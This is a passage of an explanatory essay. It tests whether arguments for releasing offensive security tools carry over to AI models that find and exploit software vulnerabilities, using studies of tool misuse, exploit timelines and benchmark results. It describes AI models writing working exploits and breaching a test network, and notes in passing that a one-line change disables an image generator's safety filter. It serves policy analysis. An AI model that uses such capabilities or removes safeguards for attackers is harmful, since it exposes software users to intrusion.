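# Where precedents from offensive security tool releases fail to transfer to AI models

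## The case for releasing attack tools and its extension to AI models

An offensive security tool is software published or sold for attacking computers, usually to test systems with their owners' consent. Security researchers have released such tools openly since the 1990s, and several of the best-known releases set off similar disputes. Critics feared the tools would arm criminals. The researchers answered that criminals could already do what the tools did, and that the people defending networks needed to see it done. In 2026, some security practitioners gave the same answer about AI models that find and exploit flaws in software.

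### The terms, explained on one flaw

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what it should not. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, contained one for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches of bytes have arrived, so that the sender repeats only the missing ones. OpenBSD's code for reading these reports checked that the end of a stretch was plausible but did not check the start. According to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a start value about two billion away from the true one overflows the arithmetic, so the system treats the same number as both before and after the bytes it is tracking. It then deletes the only entry in a list, tries to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashes.

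A script that sends such a report to an OpenBSD machine is an exploit, which is code or a procedure that turns a vulnerability into a working attack. Before the AI developer Anthropic told OpenBSD's maintainers about the flaw, it was a zero-day, meaning that the software's makers did not know of it and so had not fixed it. The maintainers then wrote a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, but it protects only the machines whose owners install it. On other machines the flaw is now an n-day, publicly known and still usable.

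Defenders who cannot patch at once can instead give their network monitor a detection signature, a pattern that security software uses to recognize a known tool or its traffic. Here, the signature might match any report whose start is implausibly far from the data in transit. A fuzzer is a program that finds flaws by feeding software malformed inputs, in this case millions of garbled reports, and recording which ones crash it.

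### The precedents

Seven tools come up again and again when people argue from history:

- SATAN (1995), by Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, scans the computers on a network for well-known weaknesses and lists what it finds.
- Back Orifice (1998), from the hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow, gives its user remote control of a Windows computer on which someone has installed it.
- Metasploit (2003), which H. D. Moore began and the company Rapid7 now owns, collects ready-made exploits behind one interface.
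- Mimikatz (2011), by Benjamin Delpy, extracts passwords and other credentials from a Windows machine that its user already controls.
- Cobalt Strike (2012), a commercial product by Raphael Mudge, lets testers imitate an intruder who is already inside a network and directs the captured machines from a central server.
- Kali Linux (2013), from the training company Offensive Security, is an operating system that comes with hundreds of such tools installed.
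- AFL, or American Fuzzy Lop (2013), by Michał Zalewski, is a fuzzer that keeps the inputs that reach new parts of a program and mutates them further.

AFL finds flaws that nobody knew about, while the other six mostly make known techniques easier to use.

### The argument in five steps

Farmer and Venema made an early case for releasing attack tools in December 1993, when they posted an article to the Usenet discussion network on improving a site's security by breaking into it. Venema later summed up the article in *Wietse's tools and papers* as telling administrators what crackers had long known. Farmer and Venema's argument for releasing SATAN, including later additions by others, has five steps.

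1. Attackers already have the technique. Venema and Farmer wrote in *What SATAN Is* that intruders had long exploited the problems their scanner looked for, and that intruders had far more capable tools than SATAN.
2. The tool only packages what is known. Published advisories and security handbooks already described the weaknesses on SATAN's list. The program saved its user the labor of checking for them by hand.
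3. Defenders can test themselves with it. SATAN, its authors found, inevitably turned up problems on any network of more than a few dozen systems, and an administrator who knows about a problem can fix it.
4. Makers can then patch the flaw, and defenders can detect the tool. A detector for SATAN's probes, called Courtney, was already available when *SUMMARY :SATAN*, a post on a mailing list for administrators of Sun computers, recommended the scanner to its readers.
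5. Secrecy would mostly bind the honest. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, endorse the argument that criminals can buy equivalent technology on black markets, which are closed to people who obey the law.

Few people claimed that SATAN was harmless. CERT, which issued security warnings to the early internet, advised that such a widely distributed and easy-to-use scanner would probably also help malicious people find vulnerable machines. The mailing-list post that recommended SATAN also passed on the worry that someone could turn its probes into working attacks with fairly little effort.

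Farmer and Venema also planned to release SATAN in stages. *Summary*, another post on that list, reproduced their plan to send it to selected expert sites on February 24, to selected major sites on March 15 and to the public on April 5. They kept back more intrusive tools of their own because "giving them away to the world at large" was not the goal of the project. People who cite the oldest of these precedents for unrestricted release therefore leave out the head start for chosen defenders and the judgment that some capabilities should stay private.

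### From text generators to AI that hacks

The argument reached AI in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the trained parameters of its larger versions, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for the practice in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public later. Google's Project Zero team, for example, gives a maker 90 days to produce a patch and, once the patch is out, waits another 30 days before describing the flaw.

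*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) shows that OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published its code. For some months the team shared the larger versions only with researchers who asked by email, then released them to everyone. Rowan Zellers, who worked on Grover, gave reasons similar to those in SATAN's documentation: malicious people could easily build their own model, defenders needed to know the attack to prepare for it, and keeping things secret does not make them secure. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to prove the first point. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI was withholding its model for several.

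Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, argued for openness on opposite grounds at different times. He first criticized OpenAI, saying that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he acknowledged the dangers but argued, by analogy with information security, that they were a reason for openness.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that conclusions about disclosure borrowed from software security were not well supported when applied to AI models. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders because the maker can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw entirely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. A text generator exploits people's readiness to believe fluent prose, which no update can fix. This objection was a good one in 2020, but it does not apply unchanged to a model that hacks, because such a model attacks software, where they found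 openness easiest to defend.

By 2025 there was a small literature on connecting language models to hacking tools, and researchers had to explain why they published it. Happe and Cito examined 16 papers describing 15 prototypes. Thirteen of the 15 mentioned ethics, and ten released their code or other materials. The most common justification, given by nine, was that publication helps defenders prepare. Two papers presented their work as a continuation of earlier research or traditional tools. Two pointed to evidence that attackers were already using language models, but most of the literature left this first step of the old argument unstated or assumed it. Three called their prototype too unsophisticated for real use. Happe and Cito found that at least one paper's argument conflicted with its own results, because it reported complete success in five of ten simulated networks but described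 the possible harm as limited on the grounds that its system carried only five exploits.

Happe and Cito are not neutral, since they wrote three of the papers themselves and say openly that they lean towards release. In their view, an AI-driven tool resembles sqlmap, a long-established public program that automates one kind of attack on databases. They argue that greater autonomy calls for a human to approve dangerous actions but is no reason to withhold the tool. However, they propose to publish the prompts and the code around a model, while the skill comes from the model itself, which another organization has trained and released. The comparison with sqlmap may well hold for the prompts and code, but it offers little guidance on whether to release the model.

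### Mythos, and the return of the argument in 2026

Anthropic raised that second question on April 7, 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to make it generally available. According to Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic, nobody trained this general-purpose language model specifically to hack; the ability came with improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. The team ran it as an agent, meaning that it used tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. They gave it a program's source code and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability, and it found thousands, including the OpenBSD flaw.

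Mythos Preview could exploit flaws as well as find them. In one test, the team gave the models Firefox vulnerabilities that the previous model, Opus 4.6, had found and that Firefox's next version had already patched. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete exploit the next morning. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name the ability to write exploits and chain them into a full attack as a primary reason for the limited release.

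Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a program that gave the model to 11 partner organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The organizations were to use it for defensive work, securing the most important systems before other developers' models caught up. Carlini and colleagues cite the precedent of fuzzers, which ended up helping defenders more than attackers. They expect language models to do the same eventually, after a transition in which attackers might have the advantage.

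Most of these figures come from the company that built and sells the model, and when it published them, fewer than 1% of the flaws had patches, so outsiders could check very little. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and found the model ahead of its predecessors but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably on its own. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), skeptics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

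The sharper dispute came in June, after Anthropic released two successors: Mythos 5, which ordinary customers could not use, and Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against offensive use. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, and the company disabled them for every customer. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government withdrew the order at the end of the month, after Anthropic agreed to conditions such as reporting malicious activity.

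While the order stood, its opponents relied on the oldest step in the argument, that the capability was already available elsewhere. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a way around Fable's safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the demonstration had exposed a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Security leaders from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Sophos asked the administration to lift the restriction because, as Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) summarized their view, it hurt defenders more than attackers. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organized their letter, told Hendrix (2026), in *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older Opus models and Chinese models could all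 do what Fable had done in the demonstration. He did not extend this claim to everything Mythos can do, calling it almost certainly the best model for finding bugs and singling out its skill at writing working exploits.

Joshua Saxe, a longtime security practitioner, appeals to history explicitly in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, an undated essay that apparently responds to the June order. He cites Metasploit, fuzzing, Kali Linux and the "crypto wars" of the 1990s, when the US government tried to restrict strong encryption. Each time, he writes, people raised the same fear, and the view that dual-use technology benefits defenders won because it was correct. He does not examine the cases individually, and they differ more than his list suggests. Encryption is a means of protection, Kali Linux bundles existing tools, and only fuzzing involves finding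 previously unknown flaws.

Saxe's stronger argument is that attackers had the advantage long before AI, since in his experience security testers nearly always get into the companies that hire them. If a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back, AI should by now have produced a visible surge in breaches, and he sees none. He argues that AI can instead change defense, where one engineer might direct a hundred agents that find and repair flaws. Getting there will take experiments by students, hobbyists and ordinary security staff, who need access to the models. Saxe adds that locking down a model may someday make sense, and that he will say so if the evidence points that way.

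The absence of a surge is evidence about the models that attackers could already use, but it is weaker evidence about Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from them. How much weaker depends on how close the public models come to Mythos, and Anthropic's own exploit tests suggest a somewhat different answer from Stamos's.

### What it would mean for the precedent to fail

A precedent fails to transfer when a step of the argument holds for tools but is false or weaker for models. If a step was already doubtful for Metasploit or Mimikatz, the problem is not one of transfer. The next section, on how to weigh a release, examines how well the steps held for the tools themselves. One of the five steps can also fail while another holds. For example, a model might give attackers a capability they lack, while defenders still gain more from it than attackers do.

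| Step | What is in question for a model | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attackers already have the technique | Whether they could get an equivalent model elsewhere, and how soon | Whether attackers already have the capability |
| 2. The tool only packages what is known | Whether a model supplies general skill, and flaws that nobody had found | Fixed techniques compared with general expert labour; Known flaws compared with flaws nobody has found |
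| 3. Defenders can test themselves with it | Whether they can keep up when attacks run automatically and in large numbers | Single attacks compared with many run automatically |
| 4. Makers can patch the flaw, and defenders can detect the tool | Whether there is anything fixed to patch or recognize | Patches and detection signatures, and what they can do against a model |
| 5. Secrecy would mostly bind the honest | Whether a developer can admit defenders and keep attackers out | What developers can control after release |

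## How to weigh a release, and what past tool releases show

Farmer and Venema argued that attackers would gain little from the SATAN scanner and defenders would gain a lot. Anyone weighing a release has to estimate both gains and compare them. Shevlane and Dafoe set out the considerations on each side, but they look only at deliberate misuse and leave aside other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and faster science. A release that does badly by their criteria might therefore still be worth making.

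### What determines who gains more

Counterfactual possession is the extent to which people would have a capability even without the release. An attacker might work it out alone or learn it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude the chance that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. They also warn against considering only the most capable attackers. An intelligence agency may already know a technique that thousands of petty criminals do not, and releasing it can still do harm by teaching it to the criminals.

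Defenders may also already know about the danger a publication warns of, as when a technology has a single obvious misuse. They gain more when a system has many hidden weaknesses and someone identifies one of them, as Anthropic did when it told OpenBSD's maintainers about a 27-year-old flaw in the system.

People must also be able to understand and use what they receive. A written description of the OpenBSD flaw helps a programmer who understands network protocols, whereas a finished script helps anyone who can run it. Some knowledge also helps either attackers or defenders far more than the other side. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a centrifuge design, which helps a country enrich uranium for a bomb but does not help its neighbor build a better bunker. A description of how Mimikatz extracts passwords is useful to both sides, though not necessarily equally, because administrators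 can use it to decide which parts of Windows to watch.

How much publishing a weakness helps defenders depends largely on whether a fix is available and how many more people will look for one once the weakness is public. Publication helps more with software flaws, which can be patched quickly, than with locks. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He wrote that no simple countermeasure would fully work short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he had followed the practice in computer security, where publishing a weakness usually leads to a repair.

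The last factor is the cost of distributing the fix. A website's owner can repair it for every visitor at once, but a better lock protects only the buildings whose owners buy it.

Shevlane and Dafoe recommend applying these factors to every form a release could take. Researchers can publish an idea, detailed results, working code, a trained model or an easy-to-use tool, and each helps different people.

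### The Goldilocks zone

The attackers who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

The width of the zone depends on the publication. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, nearly everyone able to apply it gains from reading about it, so the zone extends upward. This is called the Einstein case. If the publication needs almost no skill to use, the zone extends downward. This is the "script kiddie" case, after the slang for people who run others' attack code without understanding it. A ready-made exploit in Metasploit is close to this case.

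A single AI project can have several such zones. A scientific insight is worth most to capable teams that had nearly reached it, code is worth most to less capable teams, and the trained parameters help people who could not afford to train the model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta had released for download, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while answering a 750-word prompt with it cost between 0.2 and 6 cents. A model that can write exploits for people without security training may therefore extend the zone in both directions, because few people could build it and many could use it.

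The idea of weighing what each side learns predates the debate over AI, and Shevlane and Dafoe credit two earlier works for it. The legal scholar Peter Swire argued in 2004 that publishing software code tends to help defenders, because its flaws are hard to keep secret and outsiders help to improve it. By contrast, an army that published the location of its land mines would learn little from outsiders. In 2010, Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel asked when a government should publish information that terrorists could use, such as weaknesses in nuclear power plants. Their answer depended on how likely the terrorists were to know it already and on whether publishing it would help the government find and fix other weaknesses.

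Seger and colleagues applied the factors to models that anyone can download. They point out that attackers can remove a developer's safeguards. For example, deleting one line of code turns off the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Attackers can also train a model further to restore abilities that its developer had suppressed. On the defenders' side, researchers often cannot find the source of a model's misbehavior, their fixes are partial, and people who want the misbehavior have no reason to install an improved version. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that openness favors attackers more for AI than for ordinary software.

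Their points about attackers apply directly to a model that hacks, but their points about defenders apply less easily because they mostly concern flaws in the model, such as bias or a tendency to follow instructions hidden in its input. The victims of a hacking model run ordinary software, whose developers can often patch it even if nobody can patch the model.

### A formula for the comparison

Shevlane and Dafoe do not give a formula, but most of their factors fit into a simple one:

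yearly harm = N × v × s × L

- N is the number of attackers able to use the capability.
- v is the number of attempts that each of them makes in a year.
- s is the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- L is the average loss from a successful attack.

A release raises N more if attackers would not otherwise have obtained what is released (counterfactual possession) and if they are able to use it. It lowers s more if a fix is available and easy to spread. A larger L magnifies the net effect, whether good or bad. Shevlane and Dafoe's list has no factor for v, the number of attempts.

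Weighing a release means calculating the harm for the same year with and without it. The numbers in this example are invented. In both cases, 100 attackers would use the capability if they could get it, each makes one attempt a year, and a successful attack costs its victim $100,000.

| | N | s | Successful attacks | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool withheld | 80 | 50% | 40 | $4 million |
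| Tool released | 100 | 10% | 10 | $1 million |
| Model withheld | 20 | 50% | 10 | $1 million |
| Model released | 100 | 40% | 40 | $4 million |

Eighty of the 100 attackers already have something equivalent to the tool, so its release adds only 20. Defenders study the tool, install patches and learn to detect it, and the success rate drops to 10%. Even with more attackers, successful attacks fall from 40 to 10.

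Only 20 attackers already have an equivalent of the model, so its release adds 80. Defenders improve a little, which lowers the attackers' success rate from 50% to 40%, but successful attacks still rise from 10 to 40. Harm would stay level only if the success rate fell to 10%, whereas for the tool a fall to 40% would have been enough.

With v and L constant, a release reduces harm only if the success rate s falls by a larger factor than the number of attackers N rises. The model in the example is invented, and real models may differ from it. If 80 attackers already had an equivalent model, releasing it would have an effect similar to releasing the tool. If defenders used the model so well that the success rate fell to 5%, the release would halve the harm, even though it added 80 attackers.

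The formula uses averages, but the people who gain a capability from a release are probably less skilled than those who already had it, so they may fail more often or choose smaller targets. The formula also counts only attacks made with the released capability. If defenders used a model to repair their software, they would also be safer from attacks by other means, and anyone weighing the release should add that benefit separately.

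### Who uses the released tools

Measurements of the effects of past releases are scarce. Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer wrote that the two sides had been arguing for years with very little evidence. In Litvak (2020), *VB2020*, he describes compiling open-source attack libraries in many different ways, extracting the resulting patterns of machine code, and searching for them in malware that security companies had linked to particular groups. According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), he checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from published reports.

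Litvak found that attackers at every skill level used open-source tools. Some groups pasted in code they barely understood and forgot to remove telltale text. More capable criminals modified open-source components to suit their needs, and the most sophisticated groups, many state-sponsored, blended them into private toolsets. Attackers most often adopted libraries for injecting code into a computer's memory and tools for controlling a machine remotely.

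This design can show that attackers use a tool, and roughly which attackers do, but not what they would have used instead. It therefore gives an idea of N with the release but not of N without it. It also covers best the groups that security companies have studied and named. Attackers' reasons for adopting the tools give some help in estimating N without the release. Litvak (2020) writes in *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* that unsophisticated attackers use the tools to make up for research and development they cannot do themselves, which puts these attackers in the Goldilocks zone.

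Releasing a tool can help even attackers who already have the capability, because it makes them harder to identify. Turla, a skilled espionage group, spent two years using Metasploit for its first entry into networks. Litvak told The Daily Swig that this gave the group cover, because a victim who noticed the intrusion would find only a generic tool that anyone could have used. An assessment based only on whether attackers would have had the capability without the release would miss this benefit.

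The same study also helped defenders. Code is harder to disguise than text, so Litvak could write detection signatures that recognized the open-source components inside otherwise unfamiliar malware. Intezer searched for one memory injection library and found many samples from the Lazarus hacking group that almost no security product had detected.

Counts of the servers that direct malware also show wide misuse. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that the security company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 such servers during 2020, and that Cobalt Strike and Metasploit were the most common tools on them. The count may overstate these two tools' share of attacks, since servers running well-known tools are among the easiest to recognize.

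Cobalt Strike is also a paid product, but its price evidently did not keep it from criminals. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, notes that attackers steal licenses and crack trial versions. The entry, updated in May 2026, now includes a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker combined AI with older public tools.

### Attacks before and after a flaw becomes public

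The claim that attackers already have a technique is easiest to check for single flaws, because security companies keep records of old files. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras, who worked at Symantec, started with publicly disclosed flaws in Windows and Windows programs and looked up which malware exploited each one. They then used the malicious files' digital fingerprints to find when each file first appeared in the download history of 11 million computers running Symantec's anti-virus software. If a file had appeared before the flaw became public, someone had carried out a zero-day attack.

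Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws from 2008 to 2011 that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which were not previously known to be zero-days. On average, the attacks had gone on for 312 days before disclosure. In 15 of the 18 cases, the exploit had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied. Their databases gave a date for the first public exploit in only four cases. In all four, the public exploit came out within a day of disclosure, although attackers had already been using working exploits for 8 to 30 months.

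After disclosure, attacks on these flaws increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000. The number of different malicious files also rose sharply, which the researchers attribute mainly to other malware authors reusing proven exploits. Of the flaws they studied that attackers exploited only after disclosure, 42% were attacked within 30 days.

In these cases, "attackers already have it" was true of a few attackers but not of many who arrived later. The study cannot show how much of the growth came from publishing attack code, because disclosure brings news of the flaw, exploits, patches and detection signatures at about the same time.

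At disclosure, Bilge and Dumitras also switched from counting downloads of malicious files to counting detections by anti-virus software, which can recognize an attack only once it has a signature. This change might explain a doubling, but it is a less convincing explanation for growth of many thousandfold. By their own count, their method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had reported, partly because malware that alters itself has no stable fingerprint.

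The study measured roughly N × v, the total number of attempts, but not s. Many of the detections after disclosure must have been attacks that the anti-virus software stopped, so attempts could have risen far more than successes.

### Whether public exploit code speeds up attacks

A more direct test compares flaws that have published exploit code with flaws that don't, or code published before a patch with code published after it. Kenna Security, a security company, commissioned the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, to make both comparisons. The earlier of two reports examined 473 flaws that were disclosed in 2019 and later exploited. Exploitation appeared sooner when the code came out before the patch, but Duo, another security company, cautioned in its account of the report that defenders might still benefit from seeing the code. Only 6% of the flaws turned up in attacks on more than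 one in 100 organizations.

TMCnet (2020) reported a subtler doubt, that published code might help security companies write signatures sooner, so that they detect attacks earlier even if the attacks began no earlier. The 2021 follow-up, Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, tested this possibility with records of unpatched flaws at nearly 500 organizations and attack detections from the security company Fortinet, among other sources.

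They found no sign that early code helped defenders in either of the ways they could measure:

- Organizations took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when the exploit came before the patch, and 53 days when the patch came first.
- Signatures came later. SC Magazine gives a median of 27 days when the exploit came first and four days when the patch did.
- Exploitation ran an average of 98 days earlier when the exploit came first.

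The 98-day difference depends on the length of the observation period, because the gap between the two groups grows over time. In the earlier report, which covered a shorter period, the difference was 47 days.

Exploited flaws with public exploit code drew about 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organizations. Jay Jacobs, a co-founder of Cyentia, concluded from these results that sharing exploit code publicly benefits attackers more than defenders (Help Net Security, *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*).

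The evidence against publishing exploit code before a patch exists is fairly good, but it is observational. Code sometimes comes out early because someone captured a copy that attackers were already using, in which case the attacks caused the publication. Flaws that are hard to patch may also differ from others in ways that matter to attackers. Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute write that they ruled out all other explanations for the shift, but they tested only faster repair and faster detection.

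The evidence that public exploit code does more harm than good in general is weaker, because people do not choose flaws at random when they write exploits. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* covers 75,807 flaws over six years, of which 3,164 had public exploits, and some types of flaw were much more likely to have them than others. A flaw that is easy to exploit and present on many machines will interest both researchers who publish code and criminals. To make the groups more alike, Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute repeated the comparison for flaws that let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, and the gap widened to nearly 30 times. This controls for the type of flaw but not for how widespread the affected software is.

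Their figures also give some support to the claim that attackers manage without published code. Of almost 60,000 flaws listed since 2017, 3.7% showed signs of exploitation, and the researchers knew of public exploit code for only about a third of those. But about one in five flaws with public code were exploited, compared with roughly one in 40 of the others.

How much defenders lose from early code also depends on the software. Organizations fixed half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products within about 22 days, but took around 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP software. If an exploit were published a month after the patch, most of the Google and Microsoft flaws would already be fixed, but most of the Linux and SAP flaws would not. Kenna and Cyentia recommended only that researchers allow more time between the patch and the exploit, as Google's Project Zero does with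 its extra 30 days. This is closer to Farmer and Venema's staged release of SATAN than to immediate publication for everyone.

### Why the benefit is harder to measure than the misuse

Misuse of a tool leaves traces that its benefits often don't. Malware contains recognizable code, scanners can find the servers attackers use, and security products log attacks. But when an administrator runs SATAN, repairs what it finds and never suffers a break-in, there is no incident to record. Companies usually keep the results of their security tests private, and a student taught with Kali Linux may put that training to use years later, in a different organization. Litvak told The Daily Swig that hard data on the benefits was missing, although he doubted that the benefits of complete remote-control tools outweighed their harms.

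The studies also cover the precedents unevenly. The Kenna and Cyentia comparisons concern exploits for particular flaws, which a maker can patch. They are little help in judging Mimikatz or Cobalt Strike, which people use after they have broken into a network. None of the studies tests AFL or other fuzzers, the precedent Anthropic's team relied on when it predicted that language models would eventually favor defenders. Litvak's method could not have detected misuse of fuzzers, because a fuzzer leaves no mark on the malware it helps someone write. The evidence about the best-known precedent for a tool that finds new flaws is therefore mostly practitioners' judgment. They may be right, but they have seen far more of the bugs that fuzzers helped fix than of those that attackers found and kept secret.

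Organizations that test their own networks with attack tools tend to spend more on security in general, so they would probably suffer fewer breaches than other organizations even if the tools did nothing. Comparing the two groups therefore would not show whether the tools prevent breaches. A staged release could provide a fairer test if the developer chose the early recipients at random from a pool of suitable organizations and then compared their breaches with those of the rest of the pool. Farmer and Venema picked expert sites first, and Anthropic picked the makers of critical software. Both choices made sense for protecting people quickly, but they left no comparable group without the tool.

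## Fixed techniques compared with general expert labour

Metasploit and Mythos Preview can both give a working exploit to someone who could not have written one, but they differ in how much of the attack they leave to that person. The amount left largely determines how many people become capable attackers when the tool or model is released, which is N in the formula for yearly harm.

### What Metasploit leaves to the user

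Metasploit includes an exploit for a Windows file-sharing flaw that Microsoft patched in March 2017 and the WannaCry worm exploited two months later. The user selects the exploit from a list, enters the target's network address and chooses a program to run there, usually one that gives remote control of the machine. Whoever wrote the exploit has already worked out the hard part, which is corrupting the target's memory in just the right way.

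The user still has to find a machine with this flaw. An exploit written for one version of Windows may crash another and need rewriting. Security software on the target may recognize the remote-control program and delete it, and the user then needs another program or a way to disguise this one. If everything works, the user controls a single machine, often an unimportant one. They must then find out who has logged in to it, whether Mimikatz can extract those people's passwords, and which other machines accept those passwords.

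Other tools cover most of these steps one at a time, but the user has to decide which step comes next and what to do when one fails. This matters a great deal because an intrusion succeeds only if every step does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intrusion takes four steps. A novice with a tool for every step succeeds only when the tool works unaltered, say 30% of the time, so the chance of completing all four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. An expert who can adapt the same tools succeeds at 90% of steps and completes about 66% of intrusions. Raising the novice's success rate to 80% per step would let them complete 41% of intrusions, about 50 times as many as before.

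### What a general model supplies

A test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows the difference, because the models had the traditional tools. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started on a machine running Kali Linux and had to recover an administrator's password hash, the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password. AISI told them the goal but gave them no guidance on how to reach it.

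Two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network's designers had not planted a route for the models to find. The successful models worked out their own by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing tools. If they had only run the programs that come with Kali, the older model should have succeeded too.

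The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. However, AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and one of Windows' main protections for passwords was off. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without breaking into the outer machines first. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

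A model can also attempt tasks that nobody has written a tool for. The industrial security company Dragos put one on a mock power plant network with almost no instructions. Its chief AI officer, quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), said that the model distinguished the industrial equipment from the ordinary computers on its own, then found flaws in the software that manages the plant's protective relays.

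A Metasploit exploit extends the lower end of Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone far down the skill scale, but only for one step, taking over a machine with a particular flaw. For a whole intrusion, the zone ends higher up, at people who can handle the remaining steps. A model that handles those steps could extend the zone down to people who can describe a goal and pay for the run.

Skilled attackers gain too, because even they have a limited number of experts. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that states have rarely achieved broad, lasting effects with cyberattacks partly because they lacked enough expert labour, and that AI agents will relieve this shortage. In the formula, this raises the number of attempts per attacker, v, more than it raises N.

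### How well models write exploits

The most direct example of N rising is the engineers without security training who asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. They worked at an AI company, though, so they knew how to use a model and could probably judge whether the result was plausible. The example shows that security training was not necessary, but not that anyone could have done the same.

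More systematic tests measure the model's skill without a novice involved. In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 181 attempts and gained partial control in another 29. The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. To take over a visitor's computer through a browser, an attacker normally also has to escape the sandbox, a barrier that confines that code.

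Two benchmarks from university researchers compare models on a wider range of flaws. Cheng and colleagues describe how Mythos Preview did on both:

- ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The model receives the vulnerable version and the patch, and programs check how far its exploit gets. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, running code of its choice anywhere in V8's process, on 21 of the 41. The only other model on the leaderboard to reach that level did so on two, with the help of proprietary software built around it.
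- ExploitGym uses 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other widely used programs. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit. With some standard defenses switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks using the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 on 15.

ExploitGym comes close to testing whether a model can write the kind of working exploit that Metasploit stores. Mythos Preview succeeded on about 17% of the flaws, so in spring 2026 a stored exploit was still far more dependable wherever one existed. Anthropic ran its own models on both ExploitGym and ExploitBench, but the ExploitBench team checked the results and transcripts.

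In November 2026 OpenAI reported much higher scores for its own models. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The general model, Astra, did nearly as well, scoring 42.4% according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. This fits Anthropic's account that Mythos Preview's hacking ability came with general improvements. If most of the skill comes with the general model, a developer cannot keep it in a separate security product the way Rapid7 keeps exploits in Metasploit.

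OpenAI measured these scores itself, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification is limited. Scores from different announcements may not be comparable. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported that OpenAI gave a score of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, which is higher than the score it later gave for the newer GPT-5.6 Cyber. Either the newer model was worse at this task or OpenAI had changed the test conditions.

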